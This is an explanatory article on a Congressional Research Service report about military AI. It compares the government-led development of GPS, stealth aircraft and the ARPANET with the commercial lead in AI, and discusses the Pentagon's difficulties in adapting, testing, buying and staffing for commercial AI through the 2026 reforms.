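# GPS, stealth, ARPANET and AI: what a Congressional Research Service report says about military use of commercial technology

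## What the report says about where AI came from

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) is a background report for members of the United States Congress on the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The Congressional Research Service (CRS), an office in the Library of Congress, first issued it in April 2018 under the number R45178 and revised it at least three times after that. Most of the report covers what armed forces might do with AI, what China and Russia are doing, and what could go wrong. A few sentences on history contrast AI with older technologies of military importance, such as the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation network. Government programs developed those technologies, and businesses adopted them later. With AI, companies lead development and the Department of Defense (DOD) adapts what they make.

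Writers on defense technology use "spin-off" for technology developed for the military that later spreads to civilian use, and "spin-on" for technology developed for civilian markets that the military later adapts. "Dual-use" technology has both military and civilian applications, whoever made it first. The report's example is an image-recognition algorithm, which engineers can train to find cats in YouTube videos or terrorist activity in footage from drones over Syria.

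### The office and the versions

CRS works only for Congress. Its standard disclaimer describes it as "nonpartisan shared staff" to committees and members, and its reports lay out options without recommending one. R45178 presents its issues as questions, beginning with the right balance between commercial and government funding for AI. On that question, a general who had run the Pentagon's AI center names money as a barrier to progress. Critics answer that companies already take products 90% of the way to a usable military application, so paying for the same research twice would waste public money. Others reply that too many obstacles stand between the commercial product and the soldier. CRS does not take a side. It also offers the historical contrast as background to a decision, and a member of Congress could use it to argue for more public research or for less.

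Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow at CRS, and Nathan Lucas, a CRS research manager, wrote the first version, dated April 26, 2018. Kelley Sayler, a CRS analyst in advanced technology and global security, is the only author named on the title page of the November 21, 2019 version and also prepared the November 10, 2020 update. The 2020 update names only Hoadley as the original author.

No version of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, R45178, later than November 2020 is known. A second public archive's copy has the same date. The report is also missing from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a list of CRS publications on the subject, and from the list's November 20, 2026 edition. Both lists are selective, so the omission suggests but doesn't prove that CRS stopped revising the report.

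### The passage, claim by claim

The contrast opens "Military AI Integration Challenges", a section of the 2020 version about why the armed forces find it hard to adopt AI. The contrast includes four claims, some better supported than others.

Sayler writes that government-directed programs were the first to develop "most major defense-related technologies" from the Cold War until recently, including "nuclear technology, the Global Positioning System (GPS), and the internet". The phrase "government-directed programs" can include civilian programs as well as military ones. For this claim, Sayler cites only William McNeill's history *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), which describes how the US government set up large research organizations in the Second World War and kept funding research through the Cold War because it saw technological superiority as a measure of national strength.

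McNeill's 1982 book is good evidence for the government's part in the story. It can't support the next claim, that the technologies later spread to the commercial sector, for two of the three examples, because GPS and the internet had hardly any commercial market in 1982. The claim may well be right, but the report makes it in half a sentence, without dates or an explanation of how the spread happened. "Spreading" could mean two rather different kinds of spin-off, one in which firms copied a government design and one in which they built products around a system the government kept running.

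Sayler writes that commercial companies now "are leading AI development" but doesn't define leading. Investment is one possible measure, and the report gives figures for it elsewhere. Hoadley and Lucas put US technology companies' investment in AI at $20 billion to $30 billion in 2016, against just over $600 million of unclassified DOD investment in fiscal year 2016, a ratio of between thirty and fifty to one. The 2020 version gives an estimated $18.5 billion of venture capital in 2019 and $2.5 billion of unclassified DOD investment, including autonomy, in fiscal year 2021. These comparisons are loose because DOD had no separate budget line for AI, and its inspector general found people within a single military service using different definitions of the term. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap as large as the one Hoadley and Lucas report.

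Although commercial companies lead AI development, the report also describes a $2 billion, multiyear investment in more than 20 AI programs by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

To support its claim about companies, CRS quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten, who told a Washington forum in November 2017 that only a few firms were developing AI, and doing so for commercial ends, which Felten found "unusual" for something "so strategically important". The small number of firms is a separate point from AI's commercial origin, since a commercial technology could have hundreds of suppliers.

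The last claim is that DOD adapts the companies' tools, though the amount of adaptation needed varies a great deal. Hoadley and Lucas describe a system from the Texas company SparkCognition that monitored engines on several of Boeing's commercial aircraft. In one case it recommended a replacement far ahead of schedule, and mechanics found a nicked fan blade. An air force that wants the same service for its own planes needs little more than different data. Self-driving vehicles need much more adaptation. Commercial developers build them for mapped roads with a reliable GPS signal, but a military vehicle may have to cross rough, poorly mapped ground while an enemy jams the signal.

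The 2018 version described a Carnegie Mellon University program that beat four people over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. The game involves hidden information and bluffing, as war does and most commercial work does not. Hoadley and Lucas cited an expert's view that companies might have little reason to build AI for such conditions, and concluded that DOD might have to turn to universities or its own laboratories. The 2018 version thus included an exception to the contrast, since there may be no commercial technology to adopt where a military problem has no civilian counterpart. The corresponding part of the 2020 version omits the example.

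### What changed after 2018

The first version of the report, from April 2018, already drew this contrast, using the same three examples, under the heading "AI Acquisitions Challenges". Hoadley and Lucas wrote that the previous decade had brought a "reversal of the traditional arrangement". They said civilian companies now led, and DOD adapted their tools "after the fact".

The passage had gained two additions by the version of January 30, 2019, nine months after the report was first published. One is a sentence on DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on AI for military use and ended because progress was slower than its backers had expected. The other is a clause saying that companies are "sometimes building on past government-funded research". Its footnote cites Google, which grew out of work funded by a grant from the National Science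 Foundation, a civilian agency. Both additions appear unchanged in the version of November 21, 2019.

They change the argument more than their length suggests. The 2018 wording allows a reader to suppose that AI began in business, as GPS began in government. After January 2019 that reading is hard to sustain, because the passage now includes a large military AI program from the 1980s and an admission that some of the companies' work rests on public money. What remains is a claim about who leads now, which is narrower than a claim about who started. (The sentence on Strategic Computing begins with "Indeed", as if the program were one more example of government technology spreading to business. It fits better as a sign that the government once tried to lead in AI too.)

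After describing companies that refused defense work, Hoadley and Lucas wrote in an earlier version of the report that DOD was now "more beholden to the technology sector for developing a critical product". This was the report's plainest statement that a change in who develops a technology might also change who depends on whom. The January 2019 version keeps the refusals but drops the remark. The remark is also missing from the 2020 version, and no version explains why it was removed.

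### Where stealth comes in

The three examples do not include stealth (the design of aircraft and other systems to be hard for radar to detect) or the ARPANET, the experimental network that DARPA, then called ARPA, funded and from which the internet grew. "GPS, stealth and the ARPANET" is shorthand for the older pattern, but it isn't CRS's wording.

The report mentions stealth nineteen pages after the contrast, in a section on how much AI will change combat. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in January 2016 that the Pentagon was still working out whether commercial technologies could provide "force multipliers" like those it had gained from "tactical nuclear weapons or precision and stealth". Selva said that if they could, the military could change the way it fights, and that otherwise it would look for small improvements in what it already had. Both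 the 2018 and 2020 versions of the report include the quotation.

Selva took the commercial origin of the new technologies as given and asked about their military effect. The examples come from the Pentagon's history of "offsets", technological leads meant to keep American forces superior. The first offset was nuclear weapons and the second was precision-guided weapons. Selva's list is easy to confuse with CRS's list of government-first inventions because both include nuclear technology. A technology can transform war whichever sector developed it, so Selva's question is not evidence of how stealth came to exist.

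### What counted as AI

The report describes all AI systems of the time as "narrow", meaning that each dealt with a specific problem such as playing a game, recognizing images or navigating. Most relied on machine learning, in which a program derives its own procedure from a large set of training data. The report dates the surge of interest in AI to around 2010 and attributes it to larger data sets, better learning methods and faster processors.

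When CRS described DOD adapting commercial tools, it meant tools that each did one job, and its military examples are of the same kind. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017, applied image recognition to drone video so that analysts would not have to watch hours of it. The Army hired IBM to predict maintenance for its Stryker vehicles from 17 sensors on each one. Other projects aimed to develop pilotless aircraft, boats that patrol in groups, and ground vehicles that follow soldiers. The 2018 and 2020 versions both report that experts generally thought general AI, with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, was many decades away. Both versions predate the general-purpose language models that companies began selling to a mass market in late 2022.

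Sayler also discusses the commercial sector's role in a second report, R46458, which covers AI, hypersonic weapons, lasers, biotechnology and quantum technology. Its first version, from July 2020, attributes the rapid development and spread of technology largely to advances in the commercial sector. Sayler (2024), in *Emerging Military Technologies*, repeats the point and adds former defense secretary Chuck Hagel's warning that the trend threatens America's traditional military advantages. It still refers readers to R45178 for more on AI.

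At a subcommittee hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on May 19, one speaker drew the contrast more bluntly, saying that private companies were leading the new wave of warfare and that government-funded laboratories and research institutions were not the ones "coming up with all the stuff". This account leaves out the public research that CRS had acknowledged since January 2019.

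## How GPS, stealth, the ARPANET and AI were funded and built

The one book that CRS cites came out in 1982, and histories written since then cover the commercial spread of GPS and the internet. These histories make it possible to compare the four technologies by who paid, who did the work, who used them first and who controlled their use afterwards. Government money supported the early work on all four, including AI, and companies or universities did much of the building each time. AI differs from the other three mainly in who pays for it now and who owns the result.

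| Technology | Who paid | Who did the work | Who used it first | Who controlled later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | DOD | Military laboratories, the Aerospace Corporation, Rockwell | Military testers, then civilian surveyors | DOD runs the satellites; companies sell receivers freely |
| Stealth aircraft | DARPA and the Air Force | Lockheed and Northrop | The Air Force | DOD, under secrecy |
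| ARPANET | ARPA; the National Science Foundation paid for its successor | BBN and universities | Researchers with government sponsors | Federal research agencies, then no single owner |
| AI | ARPA and other public funders, later mostly companies | University laboratories, later mostly companies | Researchers, then commercial customers | Largely the companies that own the models |

### GPS

The Navy and the Air Force had both worked on satellite navigation for years before GPS. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed Transit for the Navy, and it went into operation in 1964, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Transit gave a position in two dimensions about once an hour, and civilians soon used it too, according to The Space Review. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time radio signals take to arrive,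 so an error in a satellite's clock causes an error in position. The Naval Research Laboratory's Timation program addressed this by putting very stable clocks into orbit. Project 621B, an Air Force study that began in 1964, launched no satellites but supplied the signal design that GPS later used.

On April 17, 1973, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements ordered the services to combine their satellite navigation efforts in one program office under the Air Force. That December, the Pentagon approved a test phase, with about $100 million for four satellites, their rockets, receivers, a control station and trials. Rockwell International, a private contractor, built the satellites. No service wanted to pay the whole cost of a system that all of them would share. According to *The Global Positioning System*, a book by the research organization RAND, the program lost its funding for 1980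 through 1982, and the secretary of defense's office had to restore it.

Civilian use was part of GPS planning from the start. Clements asked the designers to consider civilian needs in 1973, and DOD announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Popular accounts date civilian access to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it had strayed into Soviet airspace. Two weeks later the White House offered GPS to civilian aircraft, and the RAND book treats that offer as the first American statement on civilian use. The space policy analyst Weeden (2025) found no directive behind the offer that changed the program, and the steps taken in 1973 and 1981 make his the better-supported account.

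Companies began selling GPS receivers to land surveyors in the mid-1980s, when only a few satellites were in orbit. Surveyors could use the unfinished system because they could wait for satellites to pass overhead. The industry estimated that a GPS survey cost a fifth to a tenth as much as a conventional one. Sales to surveyors helped pay for research on better receivers. GPS had its first major test in combat during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990–91. The armed forces had too few receivers of their own, so DOD bought 10,000 from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems. Nearly 90% of the receivers used in that war were commercial models, according to RAND's *The Global Positioning System*. GPS is a standard example of spin-off, but by then it also involved a good deal of spin-on, with the military buying civilian products to use with its own satellites.

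DOD kept control of the satellites and for years added a random error to the public signal so that enemies could not exploit its full accuracy. This practice, called selective availability, gave civilians positions accurate to about 100 meters. During the Gulf War, DOD switched the error off because so many American soldiers were carrying civilian receivers. The Department of Transportation later set up a system to broadcast corrections to aircraft. Weeden points out that one federal agency was therefore running a program to undo another's. President Clinton's 1996 policy promised to end selective availability within ten years, and he ordered it off on May 1, 2000. Turning it back on would take a president's authorization, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Sensational Signal*.

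RAND's researchers compared GPS with the interstate highways, which also began with a partly military purpose. Businesses profited from using the highways, but hardly at all from new knowledge of how to build them. Companies that sell receivers or maps similarly profit from using GPS, while DOD still operates the system and pays for most of it. DOD's control is limited, however. The U.S. government tried and failed to persuade the European Union not to build a rival network, Galileo.

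### Stealth

The government paid for the development of stealth aircraft from the start, which fits the first half of the CRS claim very well. The second half hardly applies, because almost nothing passed to civilian industry.

The fullest account of how stealth was developed comes from *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), a history that DARPA commissioned. In 1974 Chuck Myers, an official in the Pentagon's research office, proposed a combat aircraft that radar and heat sensors could barely detect. He called the idea Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a play. The aircraft's shape and coatings would help it avoid detection, whereas existing tactics relied on support planes to jam enemy radar. DARPA paid several companies for studies but did not invite Lockheed because it did not consider the company active in tactical aircraft. Lockheed asked to join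 and did the early work without pay. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs, and Lockheed won the contract to build two test aircraft under the name Have Blue.

The Air Force, the obvious customer, saw little use for a slow plane that maneuvered badly and could fly missions only at night. It agreed to share the cost provided the money didn't come from its existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. Have Blue flew successfully in 1977. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, then pushed the program to skip the usual prototype stage and develop an operational aircraft in great secrecy. He chaired the review panel and kept the authority to decide. Lockheed delivered the first F-117A in 1981, and the plane became operational in October 1983, according to DARPA's *Tacit Blue*. Northrop's research led to the B-2 bomber.

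Stealth never had a civilian market. Airlines want air traffic controllers to see their planes, and secrecy would have kept the methods from other companies even if they had wanted them. The technology did spread to other weapons, such as cruise missiles, drones and the F-22 fighter. Stealth is good evidence that a government can lead a technology from idea to use, but not that military technology spins off into civilian products, so CRS was right to leave it off its list.

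### The ARPANET

The ARPANET led to a huge civilian industry, though a civilian agency was responsible for much of that transition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, ARPA paid for the network, and BBN, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won the contract to build it. The BBN engineer Severo Ornstein had doubts at the time: "I can't see what one would want such a thing for." In 1969 the network linked four computers, at three universities and the Stanford Research Institute, so its first users were researchers with military funding. Hauben's *Behind the Net* credits much of the network's success to how ARPA managed its contractors.

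In the 1980s the National Science Foundation became the main supporter of computer networking. Its network, NSFNET, evolved into the internet, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Companies could sell networking equipment then but not internet service, which was still open only to people sponsored by a government research agency. In 1988 Vint Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, got permission to connect a commercial email service, MCI Mail. That broke the rule against commercial traffic on the government's network, as Defense Media Network recounts. The World Wide Web followed in the early 1990s and brought rapid growth.

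The first half of the CRS claim holds for the internet, as long as civilian agencies count. The internet may not have needed the government, though. Scientists in several countries were working on similar networks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine acknowledges that something like the internet might have appeared without ARPA. If so, military funding helped it develop sooner and gave the United States a lead.

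The government also ended up with much less control over the internet than it has over GPS. It had no satellites to own or signal to degrade. The internet consists largely of shared rules for passing data between computers, and anyone can build equipment that follows them.

### AI

Public money also paid for much of the early work on AI, some of it from the office that later commissioned the ARPANET. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, funded Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a similar effort at Stanford, according to Defense Media Network. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had the three leading AI laboratories. Their founders, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, were four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, according to *There Was No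 ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Federal funding also paid for most of the country's early digital computers, according to the National Research Council.

DARPA then became less willing to fund open-ended research. Van Atta and colleagues describe Pentagon managers in the late 1960s who feared that the agency was becoming a military version of the National Science Foundation and wanted it to deliver results. In the mid-1970s George Heilmeier, the director who let Lockheed into the stealth competition, reorganized DARPA's programs around specific military outcomes. AI laboratories had to work harder to get funding, although the field kept growing through the decade.

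The Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar program that began in 1983, was DARPA's attempt to get military results from AI on a large scale. According to War on the Rocks, its planners pictured a pyramid of technologies with better chips and computer designs at the base. Advances there would flow up through connecting layers to products at the top, which were meant to win over the armed services. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists these products as an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

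The design probably worsened the delays that ended the program, because a product at the top needed every layer beneath it to work. The program may also have suffered because nobody had a test for machine intelligence comparable to those for stealth. Engineers could measure how much radar energy an aircraft reflected, and a few flights could settle whether Have Blue worked. The government tried to lead in AI with the methods that had worked for stealth, but it lost patience before the technology was ready.

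Universities still had a large part in AI when it took off. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won a well-known image-recognition contest with a program they trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google hired them the next year. In 2017 a team of mostly Google employees published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Larger models then needed far more computing power than a university could afford, and companies paid for it because they expected civilian sales.

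### The money behind the shift

Business had been funding a growing share of American research and development for decades before that. According to *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), the federal government funded 65% of the total in 1960 and business funded 33%. By 2019, the federal share had fallen to 21% and the business share had risen to 71%. Over the same period, American defense research fell from 36% of global research and development to 3.1%.

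Federal spending on research more than doubled after inflation, but business spending grew to more than fifteen times its 1960 level, and other countries' spending also rose quickly. Defense's share of federal research money fell from 81% to 49%, partly because the government narrowed its definition of research and development in 2017.

The figures cover every field, from drugs to cars, so they don't show who paid for AI. A single program can also run against the national trend, as GPS did when DOD paid for its satellites. The figures do explain why DOD has lost its general influence. It could steer whole fields toward its needs when it paid for a third of the world's research, but at 3% it has to watch what others are making and work out what it can use.

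### How much of a break AI is

AI differs most from the older cases in who buys it and who owns it. The Air Force was the only buyer of the F-117 and owned every plane. DOD owned the GPS satellites and could degrade or restore the signal at will. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, own those models and sell access to the public, so DOD is one customer among many. DOD would also struggle to regain the lead by spending more, because American technology companies were already far outspending it on AI in 2016.

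There are also good reasons to doubt that this is a real break. Companies built the technology in all the older cases. Rockwell made the GPS satellites, Lockheed the stealth aircraft and BBN the ARPANET's equipment. Lockheed also did early work at its own expense. "Government-developed" has usually meant that the government paid and set the goal. And today's AI companies build on decades of publicly funded research, much of it funded through DOD.

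The integrated circuit, a chip that combines many electronic components on one piece of material, shows that private companies were already producing technology of major military importance during the Cold War. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959, largely with company money. The government then became the main early buyer. The Air Force wanted chips for its Minuteman II missile, and NASA, the civilian space agency, wanted them for the Apollo spacecraft. Those orders helped manufacturers increase production and cut prices until chips were cheap enough for ordinary computers.

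This example shows that private invention is not new. It is weaker evidence against the rest of the contrast, because the chip makers depended on government orders at the start and had good reason to build what the government wanted, while AI companies found civilian customers first. The closest precedent is the GPS receiver of the 1980s, which companies developed for surveyors and later sold to the Army. But those receivers were useless without DOD's satellites. The strongest part of the contrast is that no AI company depends on the government in quite that way.

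Scholars also dispute how easily technology passes between civilian and military use. In *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, a study of the development of weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, Verbruggen (2019) argued that spin-on is harder than people often assume. Armed forces have trouble obtaining civilian technology, must modify it to meet military standards, and must themselves develop the functions that civilians don't need. Verbruggen traces much of the present difficulty to people and organizations. Defense and civilian companies do business differently, few people have ties to both worlds, and many civilian engineers don't want to work with the military. Spin-off was slow too, with nearly twenty years between the first ARPANET connections and the first commercial email on the internet.

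## What commercial origins mean for buying AI and hiring experts

Companies own the leading AI models, so DOD gets much of its AI by buying a product and adapting it for military use. Sayler groups the difficulties under technology, process, personnel and culture. They arise in turn as engineers adapt a product, testers approve it, officials buy it and settle who owns what, and a unit decides whether it wants the product. DOD also needs people who know the technology well enough to do this work.

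### Adapting the product

Maintenance software needs little adaptation, but self-driving vehicles work poorly without good maps and a reliable GPS signal. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the driverless-taxi company Waymo still employs remote operators to guide its cars through difficult situations on city streets, even though it has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where they operate. No army has comparable data from a battlefield. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI program said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. An enemy will also try to fool the software, and this can be done by simple means: US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

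Small drones can carry only a small computer and battery. The best object-detection programs that fit on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Sending the video to a bigger computer elsewhere doesn't help when the enemy is jamming the radio link.

Adapting commercial AI works better when the buyer wants one function instead of full autonomy. Some Ukrainian drones have "terminal guidance", which keeps them heading for the target the pilot chose, even if the link fails. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Each of these systems still needs at least one human pilot.

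### Safety standards and testing

Sayler notes that a failure rate that is acceptable in a civilian product may be far too high in combat. Military standards can also be looser than civilian ones. A drone that misses its target a quarter of the time is a good weapon in Ukraine, but nobody could sell a car that failed that often.

Federal law requires DOD to test weapons in the field under realistic combat conditions, which can take years. The Navy hired Northrop Grumman in 2012 to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that first flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and decided in 2024 to give it up. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That approach works for cheap drones with human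 pilots, but it would be a reckless way to approve an autonomous fighter.

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its operational testing office and 80% to its budget. Steckler argues that the cuts will backfire, because soldiers either won't use equipment they don't trust or will get hurt using it. The cuts look especially unwise for commercial AI, because the Pentagon did not design these products and so has fewer other ways to learn where they fail.

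### Ninety-one months against six to nine

DOD's standard purchasing process starts when a military user identifies a need. Analysts compare possible solutions in an "analysis of alternatives". Contractors then build prototypes, develop and test the full system, and produce a small batch for trials. The system reaches "initial operational capability" when the forces it was built for can first use it. According to Sayler, it takes an average of 91 months to get from the start of the analysis to that point, while a company takes six to nine months to deliver a software product. At those rates, a company could complete about 10 to 15 product cycles in the time DOD takes to bring one system to initial operational capability.

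The two figures measure different things. DOD's figure covers the time from before anyone has decided what to build until after production and military trials. The commercial figure covers one round of development, which may produce an early version that the company plans to improve. The 91 months is also an average for defense programs generally, including those that have to build hardware.

Sayler attributes the 91-month figure to an internal study by CNA (2017), a research organization that works for the Navy. But that study took its timeline from a Defense Science Board report of March 2009. A program that finished that month after 91 months would have begun in 2001.

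Slow hardware doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, though. CNA gives a separate average of 81 months for information technology programs, enough time for nine to 13 full commercial cycles. By 2015 DOD had a procedure for adapting commercial software and delivering it in installments, nominally every one to two years. On that schedule, companies would be only about 1.3 to four times as fast as DOD. But that schedule was only a target, and DOD warned in its own instruction that frequent reviews could overwhelm the process.

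CNA's timeline supports a better argument, which doesn't depend on a comparison with the commercial sector. Military and civilian staff changed jobs about every three years, and the technology changed about every two. An average program therefore outlasted two sets of managers and nearly four generations of technology. By the time a system reached its users, the people who wrote the requirements had usually left and the requirements were out of date. *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski 2017), a shorter companion to the CNA study, lists this mismatch first among four gaps facing DOD. The mismatch can affect AI twice, because DOD often buys an algorithm separately and then has to fit it into a larger system with its own schedule.

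Sayler's counterexample is Project Maven, the drone-video program. DOD set it up in April 2017 and was using a commercially acquired prototype in combat by December, which is as fast as a company would move. But Maven had an easier job than most programs because the drones were already flying and their video was accumulating. Critics said DOD would have to repeat the result on a much larger scale.

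Maven eventually grew. According to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, supported American strikes on Iran in 2026. Maven took eight months to reach its first combat use and nearly nine years to reach its use in those strikes, so the measured time to adoption depends as much on the endpoint chosen as on the speed of the work.

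### Why companies stay away

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, asked 12 innovative companies what deterred them from defense work. Sayler reports that all 12 cited the complexity of the purchasing process. GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) also lists their complaints about long contracting times, unstable budgets, special contract terms, inexperienced contracting staff and demands for their intellectual property. One company compared two proposals for similar products. The DOD proposal took 25 full-time employees 12 months and cost millions of dollars, while the commercial one took three part-time employees two months and cost thousands.

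Interviews like these are a good way to learn what discourages companies from selling to DOD. They can't show how many companies stay away, or whether complexity explains why these companies do while others sell to DOD. Regular defense contractors face the same rules and may dislike them just as much, but GAO had no comparison group. Not all 12 companies had avoided the Pentagon, although Sayler's wording suggests they had. GAO picked companies with limited defense work, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Palantir later worked on Maven, which shows that a company can complain about the process and still get through it.

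Sayler also writes that nearly 80% of surveyed leaders at top Silicon Valley companies rated the technology industry's relationship with DOD as poor or very poor. The survey was broader than this description suggests. It comes from *The Rocky Relationship Between Washington and Silicon Valley*, published in July 2017 by the Copia Institute, a research organization, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The respondents included policy leaders, academics and consultants as well as technology executives. They were asked about collaboration between technology companies and everyone who works on international security policy, a far wider group than DOD.

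CNAS and the Copia Institute called their sample small and "nonscientific", and collected the answers before the 2016 election. They chose people with experience in both technology and policy who could explain what goes wrong, so the 80% doesn't measure opinion across Silicon Valley. Many respondents complained of productive meetings that led to nothing further. All but two also thought technology companies could gain from working more closely with the policy community.

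Intellectual property is a more specific worry, because DOD often wants rights to a contractor's software and technical data. With "unlimited rights", DOD can use and share them for any purpose. With "government purpose rights", it can share them with other contractors, including competitors, for government work. "Limited" or "restricted" rights keep them mostly inside the government. An official told GAO that intellectual property was the "life blood" of technology companies, yet DOD was pressing them for the broader rights.

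DOD has good reason to ask for data rights. *Weapon System Sustainment* (GAO, 2025) explains that without enough of them, DOD can't maintain a weapon itself or hire someone else to do it. Commercial origins make the conflict harder to settle, because an AI company that gives away its methods could lose its main business, whereas Lockheed had no civilian customers for stealth aircraft. In October 2019, DOD issued instructions that created a group of intellectual property specialists and required a plan for each program. Six years later, GAO still found room for improvement in how DOD planned and managed data rights.

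### Resistance inside the services

Users may still not want a product that clears all these hurdles. Members of Project Maven told CRS that people resisted AI because it disrupted their work without always bringing an obvious benefit. Sayler adds that a service may reject AI that threatens its favorite equipment or missions.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites his experience with the Army's pairing of Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, which began in 2014. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army nevertheless kept the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods but refuses to drop them once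 it adopts them.

The Shadow came from a defense contractor, so commercial origins did not cause this failure. The Air Force had been just as unenthusiastic about stealth in the 1970s, when a senior Pentagon official pushed the aircraft through. Slow purchasing isn't unique to commercial technology either. The obstacles that do come from AI's commercial origins are the need to adapt it, the dispute over intellectual property, and the supplier's freedom to withdraw.

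### Hiring experts

DOD needs its own AI experts to judge what companies offer, even if it never builds a model. Some reports that Sayler cites attribute the shortage of AI experts to salaries and research funding well below those in business. Others point to quality of life and to a belief among technology workers that they can make more change, faster, outside government. A national commission on AI found in 2019 that experts would be willing to serve if the government offered a stronger sense of purpose and a better technical environment. If that is right, higher pay alone won't end the shortage.

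Hostility to military work seems to be a smaller obstacle than the protests that led Google to leave Project Maven might suggest. In *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reports a survey of 160 American AI professionals. Of these, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects with DOD funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. However, being neutral about a project doesn't mean someone would leave a well-paid job to work on it.

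Sayler describes two ways to bring in experts temporarily or part-time instead of competing to hire them for their whole careers. The Defense Digital Service, founded in 2015, brought in technology workers for one or two years, and its former director called it a "tour of duty for nerds". Former deputy defense secretary Bob Work proposed an AI Training Corps modeled on the military reserves. DOD would pay for a member's advanced technical education, and in return the member would train with government systems for two days a month and join major exercises for two weeks a year. The government could also call members up in a national emergency.

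By 2026 the military was trying several other routes, but Steckler thinks they are too small and too concentrated at senior levels. The Army can commission civilian specialists directly as officers, but in 2023 the head of the Army Reserve called the program a "disaster". Its best-known recruits are technology executives who became senior advisers. The Army has also created career paths for AI officers and robotics technicians. The AI officers need graduate-level qualifications, which will probably keep their numbers low. The technicians won't serve in units smaller than a brigade, which typically has several thousand soldiers.

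Other incentives discourage officers from specializing in AI. Officers who went through the Army's AI scholar program have had worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered an end to Pentagon-funded study at many leading technical schools. DOD also lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, including people who knew how to buy and test complicated systems. Steckler wants the military to train AI specialists in-house on the same scale as pilots and intelligence staff, and place them in fighting units.

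### Reforms and results in 2025 and 2026

DOD issued an interim policy for buying software faster in January 2020. It went further in 2025, when it abolished its formal system for setting requirements, which was notorious for its paperwork, and gave single executives control over whole groups of related programs. Congress wrote parts of two reform bills into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026.

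It is too early to compare the results with the old 91 months. Steckler sees the case for the changes but worries that without minimum standards, companies may no longer know what to build, and that one office will now have to do the work of several. The F-35 fighter program has had more than a decade of delays even though a single office has run it since 2001.

Two recent drone programs had very different results. The Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them a model that cost about $100,000 each. Officials who worked on it blamed the existing contracting procedures, which the military services insisted on using. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and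 the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. That contract came through a program that began in 2022, so the 2025 reforms don't explain its speed.

GenAI.mil, DOD's internal platform for commercial AI models, is evidence that DOD can adopt commercial technology quickly. Joshua Marcuse's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (CNAS, 2026) reports that the platform opened 54 days after the order to launch it and had 1.7 million active users by August 2026, more than 42% of the defense workforce. Those users had built 100,000 custom agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for them. On May 19, 2026, Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to DOD and the public on the same day.

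Marcuse is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplies the platform, and doesn't explain what makes a user "active". The 54-day count also excludes earlier work, since DOD had signed contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025. Even so, a large bureaucracy gave its staff a commercial product very quickly.

Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than private firms in general. A hospital or bank bears the losses from its own mistakes and may be sued over them. In war, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the loss, secrecy hides failures, and fear of a rival encourages armed forces to move first. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, cites a Pentagon strategy that tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

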